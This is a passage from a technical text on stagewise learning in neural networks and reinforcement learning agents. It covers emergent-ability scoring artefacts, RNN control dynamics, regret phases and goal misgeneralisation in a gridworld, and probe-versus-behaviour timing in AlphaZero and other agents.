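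Psychologists had the same difficulty with Jean Piaget's theory that children's thinking develops in stages. *Stagewise cognitive development* (Van Der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) derived criteria for a real transition from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how smooth changes in conditions can produce abrupt changes in a system. These include a spurt in performance, greater variability, and test scores that fall into two clusters. If children of the same age score either high or low, and few score in between, the passage from low to high must be quick. *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar) applied tests of this kind to a neural network learning to predict which way a balance scale would tip. The clustering test is easy to run on artificial agents because an analyst can train 50 robots from different random seeds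 and compare them at the same checkpoint.

### Jumps that come from the measure

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score performance. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined reports that language models suddenly gain abilities, such as arithmetic, once they are large enough. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p^L, which can rise sharply while p rises steadily.

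The same thing happens to a robot that needs ten correct moves in a row to dock with its charger and receives a reward only if it docks:

| Probability that each move is correct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct moves | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Probability of docking | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

A small test makes the effect worse. At p = 0.5, a test of 100 episodes would include no successful docking about nine times in ten, and the robot would then seem to have no ability.

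Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement with model size became gradual. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on a large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, both of which mark an answer as either right or wrong.

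That argument concerns models of different sizes, but it applies equally to checkpoints of one agent. In reinforcement learning, the reward itself often causes the problem, because many tasks give a reward only for complete success. The jump in the robot's return in the table is real, and its owner would notice it, but it doesn't show that something inside the robot changed just as suddenly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends using a continuous score where possible, separating easy cases from hard ones, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. For the robot, a suitable continuous score would be the probability it assigns to the correct move.

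Some jumps still appear when performance is scored on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints of language models on two exam-style benchmarks by both accuracy and the probability they gave to the correct answer. Both measures began to improve markedly only after the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. Such agreement is good evidence against a scoring artefact, although measures that come from the same outputs tend to move together anyway.

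Repeating the training run is just as important. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small networks to add numbers and found that their scores on longer sums fell into a high cluster and a low one, depending on the seed. Selecting particular seeds could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump as network size increased.

The choice of horizontal axis can also create an apparent jump. Suppose a skill grows in proportion to training and reaches its maximum at step 10,000. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the first 1,000 steps take up three quarters of the length, and the skill is below a tenth of its final level throughout them. Steady growth then looks like a long plateau followed by a late surge.

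### Steering a mass without seeing its velocity

In a simple enough system, equations can show why a curve goes flat. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. At each step, the mass moves by its velocity, and the velocity changes by the force that the network applies:

next position = position + velocity

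next velocity = velocity + force

The network receives only the position. Each 50-step episode starts with the mass at a random position and velocity. Training minimises a loss equal to the average of squared position plus squared velocity, and the loss curve serves here as an inverted reward curve. Ger and Barak computed the gradient of the loss directly, whereas most reinforcement learning has to estimate it from sampled rewards.

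The loss fell quickly, stayed flat, and then fell again. In stage 1, the network learned to push the mass back towards the target with a force proportional to its distance. In stage 2, while the loss was flat, the network learned to account for velocity. In stage 3, it refined its control until the mass moved quickly to the target without overshooting.

To explain these stages, Ger and Barak treated the mass and the network as a single system. They simplified the network by removing its nonlinearity, keeping its input weights fixed and restricting its recurrent weights to a simple form. They then put the position and velocity x and the hidden state h into one long vector s, so that a single matrix P takes the whole system from one step to the next:

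sₜ₊₁ = P sₜ, where P = [ A, Bzᵀ ; mCA, W ]

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, which work as follows:

| | Contribution of the mass | Contribution of the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| To the next state of the mass | A: the mass keeps moving | Bzᵀ: the network applies a force |
| To the next hidden state | mCA: the network observes the new position | W: units influence one another |

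Here m holds the input weights, z the output weights and W the recurrent weights. A describes how the mass moves by itself, B adds the force to its velocity, and C picks out the position, which is all the network observes. With 100 units plus position and velocity, P is a 102 × 102 matrix. Each of its eigenvalues is the factor by which one pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks at each step, so the mass settles at the target only if all eigenvalues have a magnitude below 1.

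### Why reacting to position is not enough

In stage 1 the recurrent weights are close to zero, so the hidden state reflects only the current position. The force is then σ times the position, where σ = z·m measures how well the output weights line up with the input weights. If a disturbance grows by a factor λ at each step, the two rules for the mass become

λ × position = position + velocity

λ × velocity = velocity + σ × position

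The first rule means that velocity = (λ − 1) × position. Putting this into the second gives (λ − 1)² = σ, so the eigenvalues are

λ = 1 ± √σ

If σ is 0.04, the force pushes the mass away from the target and one eigenvalue is 1.2, so an error grows by a factor of about 9,000 in 50 steps. If σ is 0, there is no force, and a mass that starts at the target with a velocity of 1 is 50 units away after 50 steps.

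If σ is −0.04, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i. The imaginary part makes the mass swing back and forth about once every 32 steps. The magnitude is √1.04, or about 1.02, so errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 over 50 steps. A mass that starts at the target with a velocity of 1 stays within about 11 units of the target during the episode. This is much better than drifting, which explains why training settles on a small negative σ. But the policy is tolerable only because episodes are short; over 200 steps, the swings would grow by a factor of about 50.

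The swings grow because the network and the mass form a loop, in which each force changes the position that the network observes next. The eigenvalues of W, which describe the network alone, have magnitudes of at most about 0.1 at the start of training and hardly change in stage 1, so a disturbance confined to the hidden units would die out within a few steps. An analysis must therefore include the mass to reveal the instability. Li and colleagues likewise included the environment when they measured whether disturbances to their agents grew or shrank.

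### What changes while the loss is flat

No value of σ can stabilise the mass, because at least one of the numbers 1 ± √σ always has a magnitude of 1 or more. The force has to depend on velocity too. The network can estimate velocity by comparing the current position with a trace of earlier positions in its hidden state, which requires recurrent weights.

Ger and Barak measured how strongly the network responded to each quantity by fitting a regression to its recorded forces:

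force ≈ −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity

As long as the mass swings, the squared magnitude of the main eigenvalues is 1 + k₁ − k₂. With k₁ = 0.04 and k₂ = 0, this is 1.04, as before. Raising k₂ to 0.1 lowers the squared magnitude to 0.94, and errors shrink to about a fifth of their size over 50 steps. The swings die away only if k₂, the response to velocity, is larger than k₁, the response to position. In the trained network, the plateau ended just as k₁ and k₂ reached the stable region.

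The loss was therefore flat while the mechanism was changing. Ger and Barak attribute the plateau to a conflict within each episode. Pushing harder against the current position reduces errors early in the episode but makes the swings grow faster later. Successive updates alternated between reducing the early errors and limiting the later swings, so σ and the main eigenvalues zigzagged. To test this explanation, they started several networks from the same weights and trained them on episodes of different lengths. As predicted, longer episodes moved the eigenvalues towards stability, while shorter ones moved them away from it.

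The plateau's length also depends on the training algorithm. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small batches of episodes. With Adam, a common variant that averages recent gradients, the zigzag disappeared and plateaus were typically shorter. Someone identifying stages from the loss curve alone might therefore find a clear stage 2 with plain stochastic gradient descent and hardly any with Adam, although both networks had to learn to use velocity.

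Ger and Barak call stage 2 "building a world model", which is an overstatement for estimating one number. But their evidence that the network uses velocity is stronger than a probe's score would be. The equations show that a force based only on the current position cannot stabilise the mass, so a network that stabilises it must be using something that carries information about velocity.

### Training without feedback

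A second network, with the same design and starting weights, learned by imitation. The team fed random noise to a network that had already mastered the task, recorded its outputs, and trained the second network to reproduce them. During this training, the second network's outputs did not affect its later inputs.

The two networks improved in the same way at first and ended up with similar responses to position and velocity, but their learning differed in between. When the team let the imitating network control the mass at successive points in training, its loss rose to a sharp peak before falling. This peak barely showed in its imitation error, because a small output error adds little to that measure when it doesn't affect later inputs. When the network controls the mass, each error changes the next position, and errors can build up. Ger and Barak suggest that the imitating network increased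 its output weights too early, before its recurrent weights could keep the mass stable.

The team found similar stages in a harder task, in which a network had to make a cursor follow a target whose motion combined four rhythms, from 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second. The loss fell in steps as the network learned one rhythm after another, starting with the slowest. While it was learning the second, it temporarily got worse at the first, and the flat loss curve hid both changes.

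The exact formulas apply to linear networks, although the original nonlinear network went through the same three stages. Ger and Barak leave open whether the theory extends to sparse rewards and estimated gradients, which are the usual conditions in reinforcement learning.

### Policy phases in a gridworld

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied an agent that did learn from sparse rewards. Their task simplifies one that Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues designed for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). A mouse moves around an open area of 11 × 11 cells until it reaches a piece of cheese. If the mouse takes T steps, it receives a reward of γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.98, the reward is 0.83 for 10 steps and 0.68 for 20.

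In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The agent could see the whole grid and had no recurrent memory. The mouse and the cheese had only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the team could calculate the agent's regret exactly instead of estimating it from test episodes.

Most runs went through three phases:

1. The agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
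2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest route there.
3. It took a shortest route to the cheese.

Regret stayed roughly constant within each phase and dropped quickly between phases, so return and behaviour had their plateaus at the same times.

Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from action probabilities. They counted an agent as being in a phase if its distance from the nearest policy of that type was less than 15% of the maximum possible distance. Because the choice of threshold could create artificial stages, they varied it. Between 8% and 16%, the interval from phase 2 to phase 3 stayed within 25% of its original value, while the interval from phase 1 to phase 2 was less stable and grew by up to 43%. Above 16%, the method did not reliably separate the first two phases, and below 5% it detected none. The order of the phases is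 therefore more certain than their exact timing. The drops in regret do not depend on the threshold.

The phases also depended on the training settings. With a higher γ, wasted moves reduced the discounted return less, and agents took longer to start heading for the corner. With γ = 0.99 and the cheese in a random cell in 60% or 70% of episodes, agents skipped the corner-seeking phase, so they can learn the task without it.

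### The local learning coefficient

Elliott and colleagues also used the local learning coefficient, λ, to measure how precisely the weights had to be set for the agent to keep its level of regret. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains λ in terms of volume. For small ε, the nearby weight settings whose regret is at most ε above the current level fill a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ.

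For example, suppose an agent has two weights, a and b, both currently 0. If regret rises as a² + b², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If regret rises as a² and b has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100 but the strip's width by only 10. A low coefficient therefore means the weights can vary in many ways with little effect on regret. Elliott and colleagues treat such a policy as simple and one with a high coefficient as complex.

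A real network has too many weights for anyone to calculate the volume, so the team estimated the coefficient by sampling. A procedure made small random changes to the weights, favouring low regret and staying close to the starting point. The estimate is

λ ≈ 1,000 × (average regret of the sampled policies − regret of the original policy)

where 1,000 is a setting that the team chose. They trained 25 agents with different seeds and estimated the coefficient at several checkpoints in each phase:

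| Phase | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2. Towards the corner | 126 | 47 |
| 3. Towards the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The random changes raised regret by about 0.03 on average in phase 1 and by about 0.33 in phase 3. The phase 3 increase is large given that the return can be at most 1, so the samples were not confined to policies almost as good as the original. The estimates of λ are more useful for comparing phases than as exact values.

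Regret falls in steps while the coefficient rises in steps, so the coefficient might just be regret in another form. The team rejected a linear relationship between the two (p = 0.0001), but this doesn't rule out a curved one. Better evidence that they differ comes from the second half of phase 3, when the coefficient gradually fell in every run while the policy and its regret barely changed. The coefficient must therefore reflect something that regret does not. Elliott and colleagues interpret the fall as the network finding a simpler way to represent the same policy.

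The coefficient describes the shape of the regret function around the current weights. A change in the coefficient can help an analyst decide when to look inside the network, but it does not show which units changed or what they now represent. The team did not record hidden activity.

Hoogland and colleagues defined stages differently. In small transformers, the network design behind most language models, they treated plateaus in the coefficient as boundaries and the periods of change between them as stages. A curve that is flat, rises, flattens, rises again and ends flat has three stages by the definition used here and two by theirs. Their language model had five stages. In most of them, the team found a matching change in what the model did or how it worked, such as learning to predict a word from the one before it, but they found none in the last stage. Researchers can use the method to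 detect a change without knowing in advance what it will be, but they still have to work out what changed, and the method may miss small changes.

### When a complex policy replaces a simple one

Elliott and colleagues explain the staircases with a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not hold a single set of weights. It spreads its belief over all possible weights and shifts that belief as it gathers experience. After n episodes, the theory assigns each region of similar policies a cost, called the free energy, of approximately

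F = nG + λ log n

where G is the regret of the best policy in the region. Belief concentrates where F is lowest. Regret counts in proportion to n, but complexity only in proportion to log n, which grows far more slowly. With little experience, a simple policy can have the lower cost despite its higher regret. The better policy takes over at the critical sample size, where

n / log n = δλ / δG

Here δλ is the difference between the coefficients, and δG is the difference in regret.

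For the step from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking, δλ is about 329 − 126 = 203. If the corner-seeking policy has 0.05 more regret, the right-hand side is 203 / 0.05 = 4,060, and n is about 43,000 episodes, using natural logarithms. At 10,000 episodes, the extra regret adds 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 to the corner-seeking policy's total, while the extra complexity adds 203 × 9.2, or about 1,870, to the cheese-seeking policy's. At 100,000 episodes, the regret adds 5,000 and the complexity about 2,340, so the cheese-seeking policy has the lower total. If the regret gap were 0.1, the critical size would be about 20,000 episodes.

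This calculation does not predict when a real agent will switch, because nobody has proved that gradient training follows the Bayesian theory. Training moves a network's single set of weights through nearby settings, whereas the Bayesian learner can shift its belief to a distant region. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this gap and use the theory only to predict that regret should fall in steps while the coefficient rises. Their experiments support this prediction in one small environment. Even within the theory, the formula applies to a suboptimal policy such as corner-seeking only under an extra condition that must be checked separately.

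A conflict between early and late errors caused the plateau in Ger and Barak's network, an explanation that does not rely on simplicity. Similar steps in two reward curves therefore do not imply that the same process produced them.

### Corner-seeking and goal misgeneralisation

If the team had stopped training during phase 2, they would have had a competent agent that went to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them as if it were pursuing a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes it from a failure of capability, in which the agent loses its skills. If a mouse goes straight to an empty corner after the cheese moves, it has misgeneralised its goal, whereas bumping into walls would be a failure of capability.

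The return can hide the problem if the situations that separate the two goals are rare. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training episodes, and each episode's return is between 0 and 1. A policy that always takes the shortest route to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, too little to notice on most reward curves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as successfully trained if the share of episodes that separate the goals is no larger than the shortfall in return that is allowed in training.

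In the main experiments of Elliott and colleagues, the cheese was in a random cell in 60% of episodes, so the rarity of such episodes does not explain the corner-seeking phase. The corner-seeking agents had visibly higher regret, and further training corrected them. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the policy persists for a time because it is simpler, since heading for a fixed corner requires less precise weights than finding the cheese anywhere. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a corner-seeking agent has no regret, and the reward does not favour switching to another policy.

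Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret. Unlike average regret, regret on each level shows where the agent falls short. A corner-seeking agent has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so a method that selects high-regret levels will present more of them. The team proves that an agent trained this way, to within a small tolerance of the ideal, cannot misgeneralise on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, practical versions of the method reduced misgeneralisation compared with training on a fixed mix of levels, but did not always eliminate it.

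An analyst who suspects corner-seeking can confirm it by putting the cheese in another cell and seeing where the mouse goes, without measuring the learning coefficient or recording hidden units.

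## Whether knowledge appears in the network before it appears in behaviour

An analyst can run a probe and a behavioural test for the same knowledge on every checkpoint and see which score rises first. If the probe's score rises first, the network may hold knowledge that the agent does not yet act on, much as Tolman and Honzik's rats had learned the maze before there was any food in it. If behaviour improves first, the agent must be improving without a representation that the probe can read.

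To determine which appears first, the analyst picks a threshold for the probe score and another for the behaviour score. The onset of each score is the first checkpoint at which it passes its threshold. The lag is the behaviour onset minus the probe onset, so a positive lag means that the knowledge was readable in the network before the agent acted on it.

She also has to decide which behaviour to measure. In the mice that Drieu and colleagues trained, knowledge would appear much earlier on the unrewarded test trials than on the ordinary ones.

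### How the threshold can reverse the order

Suppose the cleaning robot is learning to avoid dead-end corridors. A probe predicts from the hidden state whether the corridor ahead is a dead end, and a behavioural test checks whether the robot drives past the entrance. Both scores run from 0 for chance to 100 for perfect:

| Episodes of training | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
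| Probe | 0 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Behavioural test | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 35 | 80 |

With a threshold of 5, behaviour improves at 10,000 episodes and the probe score at 30,000, so behaviour leads by 20,000 episodes. With a threshold of 50, the probe score reaches the threshold at 40,000 episodes and behaviour at 50,000, so the network leads by 10,000. Both thresholds are valid. Behaviour starts to improve earlier, but the probe score then rises faster and overtakes it, which a single onset for each measure can't show.

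Widely spaced checkpoints can make the order impossible to determine. If the robot had been saved only every 30,000 episodes, both scores would have passed 5 by the first checkpoint.

Noise matters as well, because a noisy score tends to pass a low threshold too early. Suppose the robot's true pass rate stays at 10% and the threshold is 15%. A test of 100 trials will reach 15 passes by luck about 7% of the time, so over ten checkpoints the chance of at least one false onset is about 53%. With 2,500 trials, this would almost never happen. So if the probe has far more test data than the behavioural test, behaviour may seem to improve first even when neither has changed.

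A very sensitive probe creates the opposite problem. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a typical linear probe was right 65% of the time on an untrained model and 99.8% of the time on the first trained checkpoint. Nearly everything the probes could detect had happened before that checkpoint, so they could not show which concept the model had learned first.

### AlphaZero in chess

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value that estimates the outcome of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore possible continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays against itself using this search, and training then adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the results of the games. *Chessformer* (2026), which uses games from an open-source recreation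 of AlphaZero, describes the process as distilling a search-assisted player back into its own network.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps. The network had 20 blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations, and the team fitted linear probes to every block at many checkpoints. Some of the concepts they probed for came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions. These included material (the value of the pieces on each side), king safety, mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

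The positions came from 100,000 human games and were the same at every checkpoint. Changes in the situations the agent encountered therefore can't explain the rise in probe scores, as they might explain the improved decoding in ForageWorld. As controls, the team fitted the probes to the raw board and to random numbers in place of a concept.

To study play, they tracked the network's own move probabilities in standard openings, without search. They also fitted a formula that predicted the network's value output from the concepts, to see which concepts the output followed. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper, examined 100 games from each of three match-ups between training checkpoints: 16,000 steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. He gave his opinion before seeing the other results.

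| Training steps | Readable from hidden activity | Value output and play |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Stockfish's overall score starts to become readable | Value starts to follow material; Kramnik calls the grasp of material crude |
| 32,000 | Many other concepts start to become readable | Value starts to follow king safety, threats and mobility; Kramnik calls the grasp of material solid |
| 64,000 | Overall score has an R² above 0.75 after block 10 | Kramnik sees a better understanding of king safety |
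| 128,000 | Overall score levels off | Piece values are close to the conventional ones; Kramnik sees better judgement of which attacks will succeed |

Standard openings appeared in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps or so, the network gave roughly equal probability to all 20 possible first moves. It then took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training, to adopt the most popular human opening, moving the king's pawn two squares. By 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to that move had risen from 20% to 80%.

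So in chess, representation and behaviour changed at about the same time. There could still be a lag of several thousand steps, because the checkpoints that Kramnik compared are a factor of two apart. The study also has no separate behavioural test for each concept. McGrath and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the network learned the value of pieces before it learned openings, but the order in which it learned two different things doesn't show whether either was readable before the network acted on it.

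The results for material show how much an onset can depend on the probe. The number of pieces each player has was readable at every step of training, even from the raw board, but the difference between the two counts became readable only after some training. A linear probe that can read two numbers should be able to read their difference, since subtraction is linear. McGrath and colleagues explain that a penalty kept most of their probes' weights at zero, so each probe could use only a small part of the network's activity. The onset for material difference is therefore the point at which the network started to represent it compactly. With a weaker penalty, the probe might have found it at step zero.

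McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run and found that the concepts developed in much the same way. Some choices of move varied far more. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% of the probability to one reply for Black, while the other two gave more than 85% to a different one. In chess theory, the two replies are about equally good. Networks with similar concepts therefore may not play alike.

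Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as forcing the win of a piece, before long-term positional play. To check this, the team ran 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The checkpoint at 64,000 steps was an estimated 365 Elo points stronger than the one at 32,000 in the tactical openings and 343 points stronger in the quiet ones. The 22-point difference is in the direction he expected, but small.

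*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines how concepts develop through the layers of a chess network rather than during training. It found that the network's preferences on most concepts were stable from layer 6 to layer 10, where its playing strength also levelled off. This describes the order in which the finished network processes a position, but the network could have learned the later layers' part of that process before the earlier layers' part.

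### AlphaZero in Hex

Unlike the chess study, the Hex study by Lovering and colleagues had a behavioural test for each concept. The simplest of the nine concepts is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and still connect the pieces.

For the bridge test, the team set up boards where a bridge would complete the agent's winning chain and the opponent was also about to win. The opponent then played into the bridge. If the agent filled the remaining cell, it won the game and passed the test. Otherwise it lost. The team built 100 boards for each concept. For concepts such as the dead cell, which can no longer affect the result, the agent passed if it never played there. The team ran the tests and the probes on 21 checkpoints.

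The pass rates improved about halfway through training, before the probes did. Both levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues propose that the search finds a concept first and the network learns it later, as it is trained to match the search's moves. The agent's pass rate rose earlier with search than when the network played alone, which supports this explanation.

*Chessformer* offers some indirect support for the idea that a network can absorb knowledge from search. It reports that new networks trained on the games of search-assisted players reached virtually the same strength whichever type of network those players used. This suggests that the quality of the search-assisted play matters more than the network behind it, but the result concerns fully trained players, not the order in which they learned.

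The Hex result is weaker evidence that behaviour comes before representation in the network itself. In a bridge test, the opponent is one move from winning, so a search that looks a couple of moves ahead can find the saving move even if the network has no concept of a bridge. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass all their winning-move tests by blocking a chain that is about to win. It would be fairer to compare the probe with the moves the network chooses without search. If their explanation is right, both should improve at about the same time, and later than the moves chosen with search.

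The definition of onset also made it easier to detect an early improvement in behaviour. The team counted a score as improved once it was 5% above its starting value. If that means 5% of the starting value, a pass rate of 10% has to reach only 10.5%, while a probe accuracy of 70% has to reach 73.5%. The behavioural tests also used only 100 boards for each concept, compared with 2,500 for the probes, so false onsets were more likely in behaviour. Pass rates later rose a lot, so the improvement was real, but how far it preceded the improvement in probe accuracy is uncertain.

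A more sensitive measure of behaviour showed improvement before the pass rates rose. On more and more boards, the correct move scored at least one standard deviation above the average move. For the bridge, this developed into reliable play about 60% of the way through training. Because the network receives the board as a plain list of cells, the team wondered whether it had spent the early period learning which cells are neighbours. But its representation of neighbouring cells began to improve only about halfway through training, after the first improvements in the behavioural tests. It remains unclear what the early rise reflects.

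By the end of training, the agent could use all the concepts that help a player connect, but it still played a pointless move in 25% of the tests for avoiding such moves. These moves may persist because they do not reduce the reward if the agent wins anyway, so a curve of games won would not show them either.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, tracked many pieces of knowledge and behaviours over the same training run. They trained 30 agents together on a version of the video game *Quake III Arena* in which two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. The agents saw only the screen and their game points. Each had a recurrent network with a fast part and a slow part. Training lasted about 450,000 games, almost every one on a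 new map.

The probes predicted the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", at five times ranging from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 features. The team fitted the probes on 4.5 million game situations and split the data by whole episodes, which guards against the false correlations described earlier. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random "yes" moment than to a random "no" moment, where chance is 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on the trained agent and 70% on a simpler agent trained only against itself.

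The agents first acquired knowledge of their own base, then of the opponents' base and of picking up the flag. Knowledge of their teammate's situation and of tagging, which sends an opponent back to base, came later. Nobody had trained the agents to answer questions about these things, though they had other auxiliary objectives, including predicting reward.

The researchers found that the network's information about one feature, whether the teammate was holding the flag, changed form during training. After 45,000 games, a linear probe on the whole hidden state could read it from many units together. By about 200,000 games, a single unit was active if and only if the teammate had the flag. Someone looking for specialised units would therefore date the knowledge about 155,000 games later than someone using the probe.

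Jaderberg and colleagues tracked behaviour by cutting the games into two-second segments and describing each step by 56 features, such as which room the agent was in and who was visible. A neural network compressed each segment into a short vector, and the team sorted the vectors into 32 clusters. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear became common early in training. Following a teammate became prominent midway through and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base was most common towards the end.

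These records could be used to test whether knowledge came before behaviour, but the team did not pair each behaviour with the knowledge it requires. For instance, they could have checked whether agents began to follow a teammate carrying the flag before or after the network encoded who was carrying it. Even if the two changes had come close together, the behaviour might have changed because the rewards did. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of game events, and the weights evolved along with the agents. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the flag. Later, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag to the other team both doubled. The rise in home defence may be due more to that larger penalty than to any new knowledge.

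Losing agents also occasionally copied a better agent's network. If an agent's knowledge and behaviour improved at the same checkpoint, the agent might have copied both from another agent. An analyst looking for a lag between the two would need to trace the line of copies back through the population and treat that line as the training run.

### Later evidence for and against a gap

More recent studies have mostly looked for the gap in transformers that learn to predict text or correct answers, not in agents that learn from reward. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained networks of six sizes on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and arithmetic. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy had stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row, a rule that makes false onsets much less likely. On the last checkpoint before that point,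 a linear probe did considerably better than the network's own answers. In the smallest network, the figures were:

| Task | Whole answers correct | Symbols the probe got right |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five symbols | 0% | 81% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% |

Billa notes that the columns measure different things, and for addition this could account for most of the gap. If each digit is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, a two-digit answer is right 56% of the time and a three-digit answer 42%. The network's 43% is within that range. For copying, the same calculation gives 35% (0.81⁵), which is too high to explain the gap, so the network was failing to produce symbols that the probe could read.

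Billa also found that the hidden activity collapsed into a few dimensions and then spread out again before the networks learned any of the hard tasks. They learned easy tasks during the collapse. But the collapse happened within the first 1,000 steps on every task, so it would have preceded anything the networks learned later. That makes it of little use for predicting when a particular ability will appear.

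*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a longer gap in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. At step 1,000 of 143,000, the earliest checkpoint studied, probes could already read the target variable almost perfectly from the hidden activity of all six models. The largest model's outputs scored 0.52 on the same scale at that checkpoint, close to chance, and did not pass 0.9 until the last checkpoint. This is good evidence that the outputs lagged behind the hidden activity, but it does not show when the information became readable, because the probes were already at their ceiling at the first checkpoint.

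Choosing test items by behaviour can make a probe curve impossible to interpret. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a network to follow chains of relations, such as finding the friend of someone's neighbour. He probed only the questions the network could not yet answer. For questions in symbols, the probe picked the right answer from 40 possibilities 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for an untrained network. For questions in English-like sentences, it was right 5.6% of the time, barely better than the 4.8% it would have got from the frequency of each answer. The network's hidden activity thus contained a little information about answers it was not yet giving.

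Lam-Muir wanted to know whether this information grew during training, but each question left the test once the network learned to answer it. If the probe's score had fallen, it could have been because only hard questions remained. He looked for a fixed set of questions that covered all 40 answers and stayed unanswered for long enough, but found none, so he reported that the curve could not be estimated. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same positions throughout, regardless of how AlphaZero behaved on them.

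Researchers cannot always use fixed test items with reinforcement learning agents. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) probed an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban for concepts that depend on the agent's own future moves. These concepts largely became readable from the network early in training. A later section covers whether the agent plans.

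Behaviour can also improve without any change in the representation an analyst is tracking. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning and probed 13 checkpoints for signs of an error in its reasoning. The share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the probe's score showed no trend. The same method could easily tell early checkpoints from late ones by the activity at the output, so it could detect effects of training. However, the gain in accuracy was small and may have come from a representation the probes did not measure.

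### What an order implies about cause

Suppose the robot's probe score rises at 30,000 episodes and the robot starts to avoid dead ends at 40,000. This order fits at least three explanations. The representation may have made the behaviour possible. The two may have developed separately, the behaviour more slowly. Or the robot may rely on some other cue to avoid dead ends and never use the information that the probe detects.

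If behaviour really does improve at 30,000 episodes and the representation forms only at 40,000, the representation can't have caused the improvement. Even then, the network may have held the same information earlier in a form too weak or too nonlinear for the probe to detect.

In AlphaZero, behaviour also affects what the network learns, because the games it plays with search become its training data. Once the network has learned a concept, its better move probabilities improve the search in turn. To test whether the search is the source of a Hex concept, researchers could train a second agent whose network does not learn from the search's moves on boards with a bridge. If bridges became readable much later in that agent, this would be good evidence for the explanation of Lovering and colleagues. If they became readable at the usual time, the network must be able to learn them in another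 way, perhaps from the results of games.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causes. For example, they did not show that failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads to failing to use it there. Anyone with their data could check whether the two kinds of failure occur on the same boards. If they do, that would be stronger evidence of a causal link than the order in which the two averages improve, although a crowded board might cause both the probe and the agent to fail for unrelated reasons.

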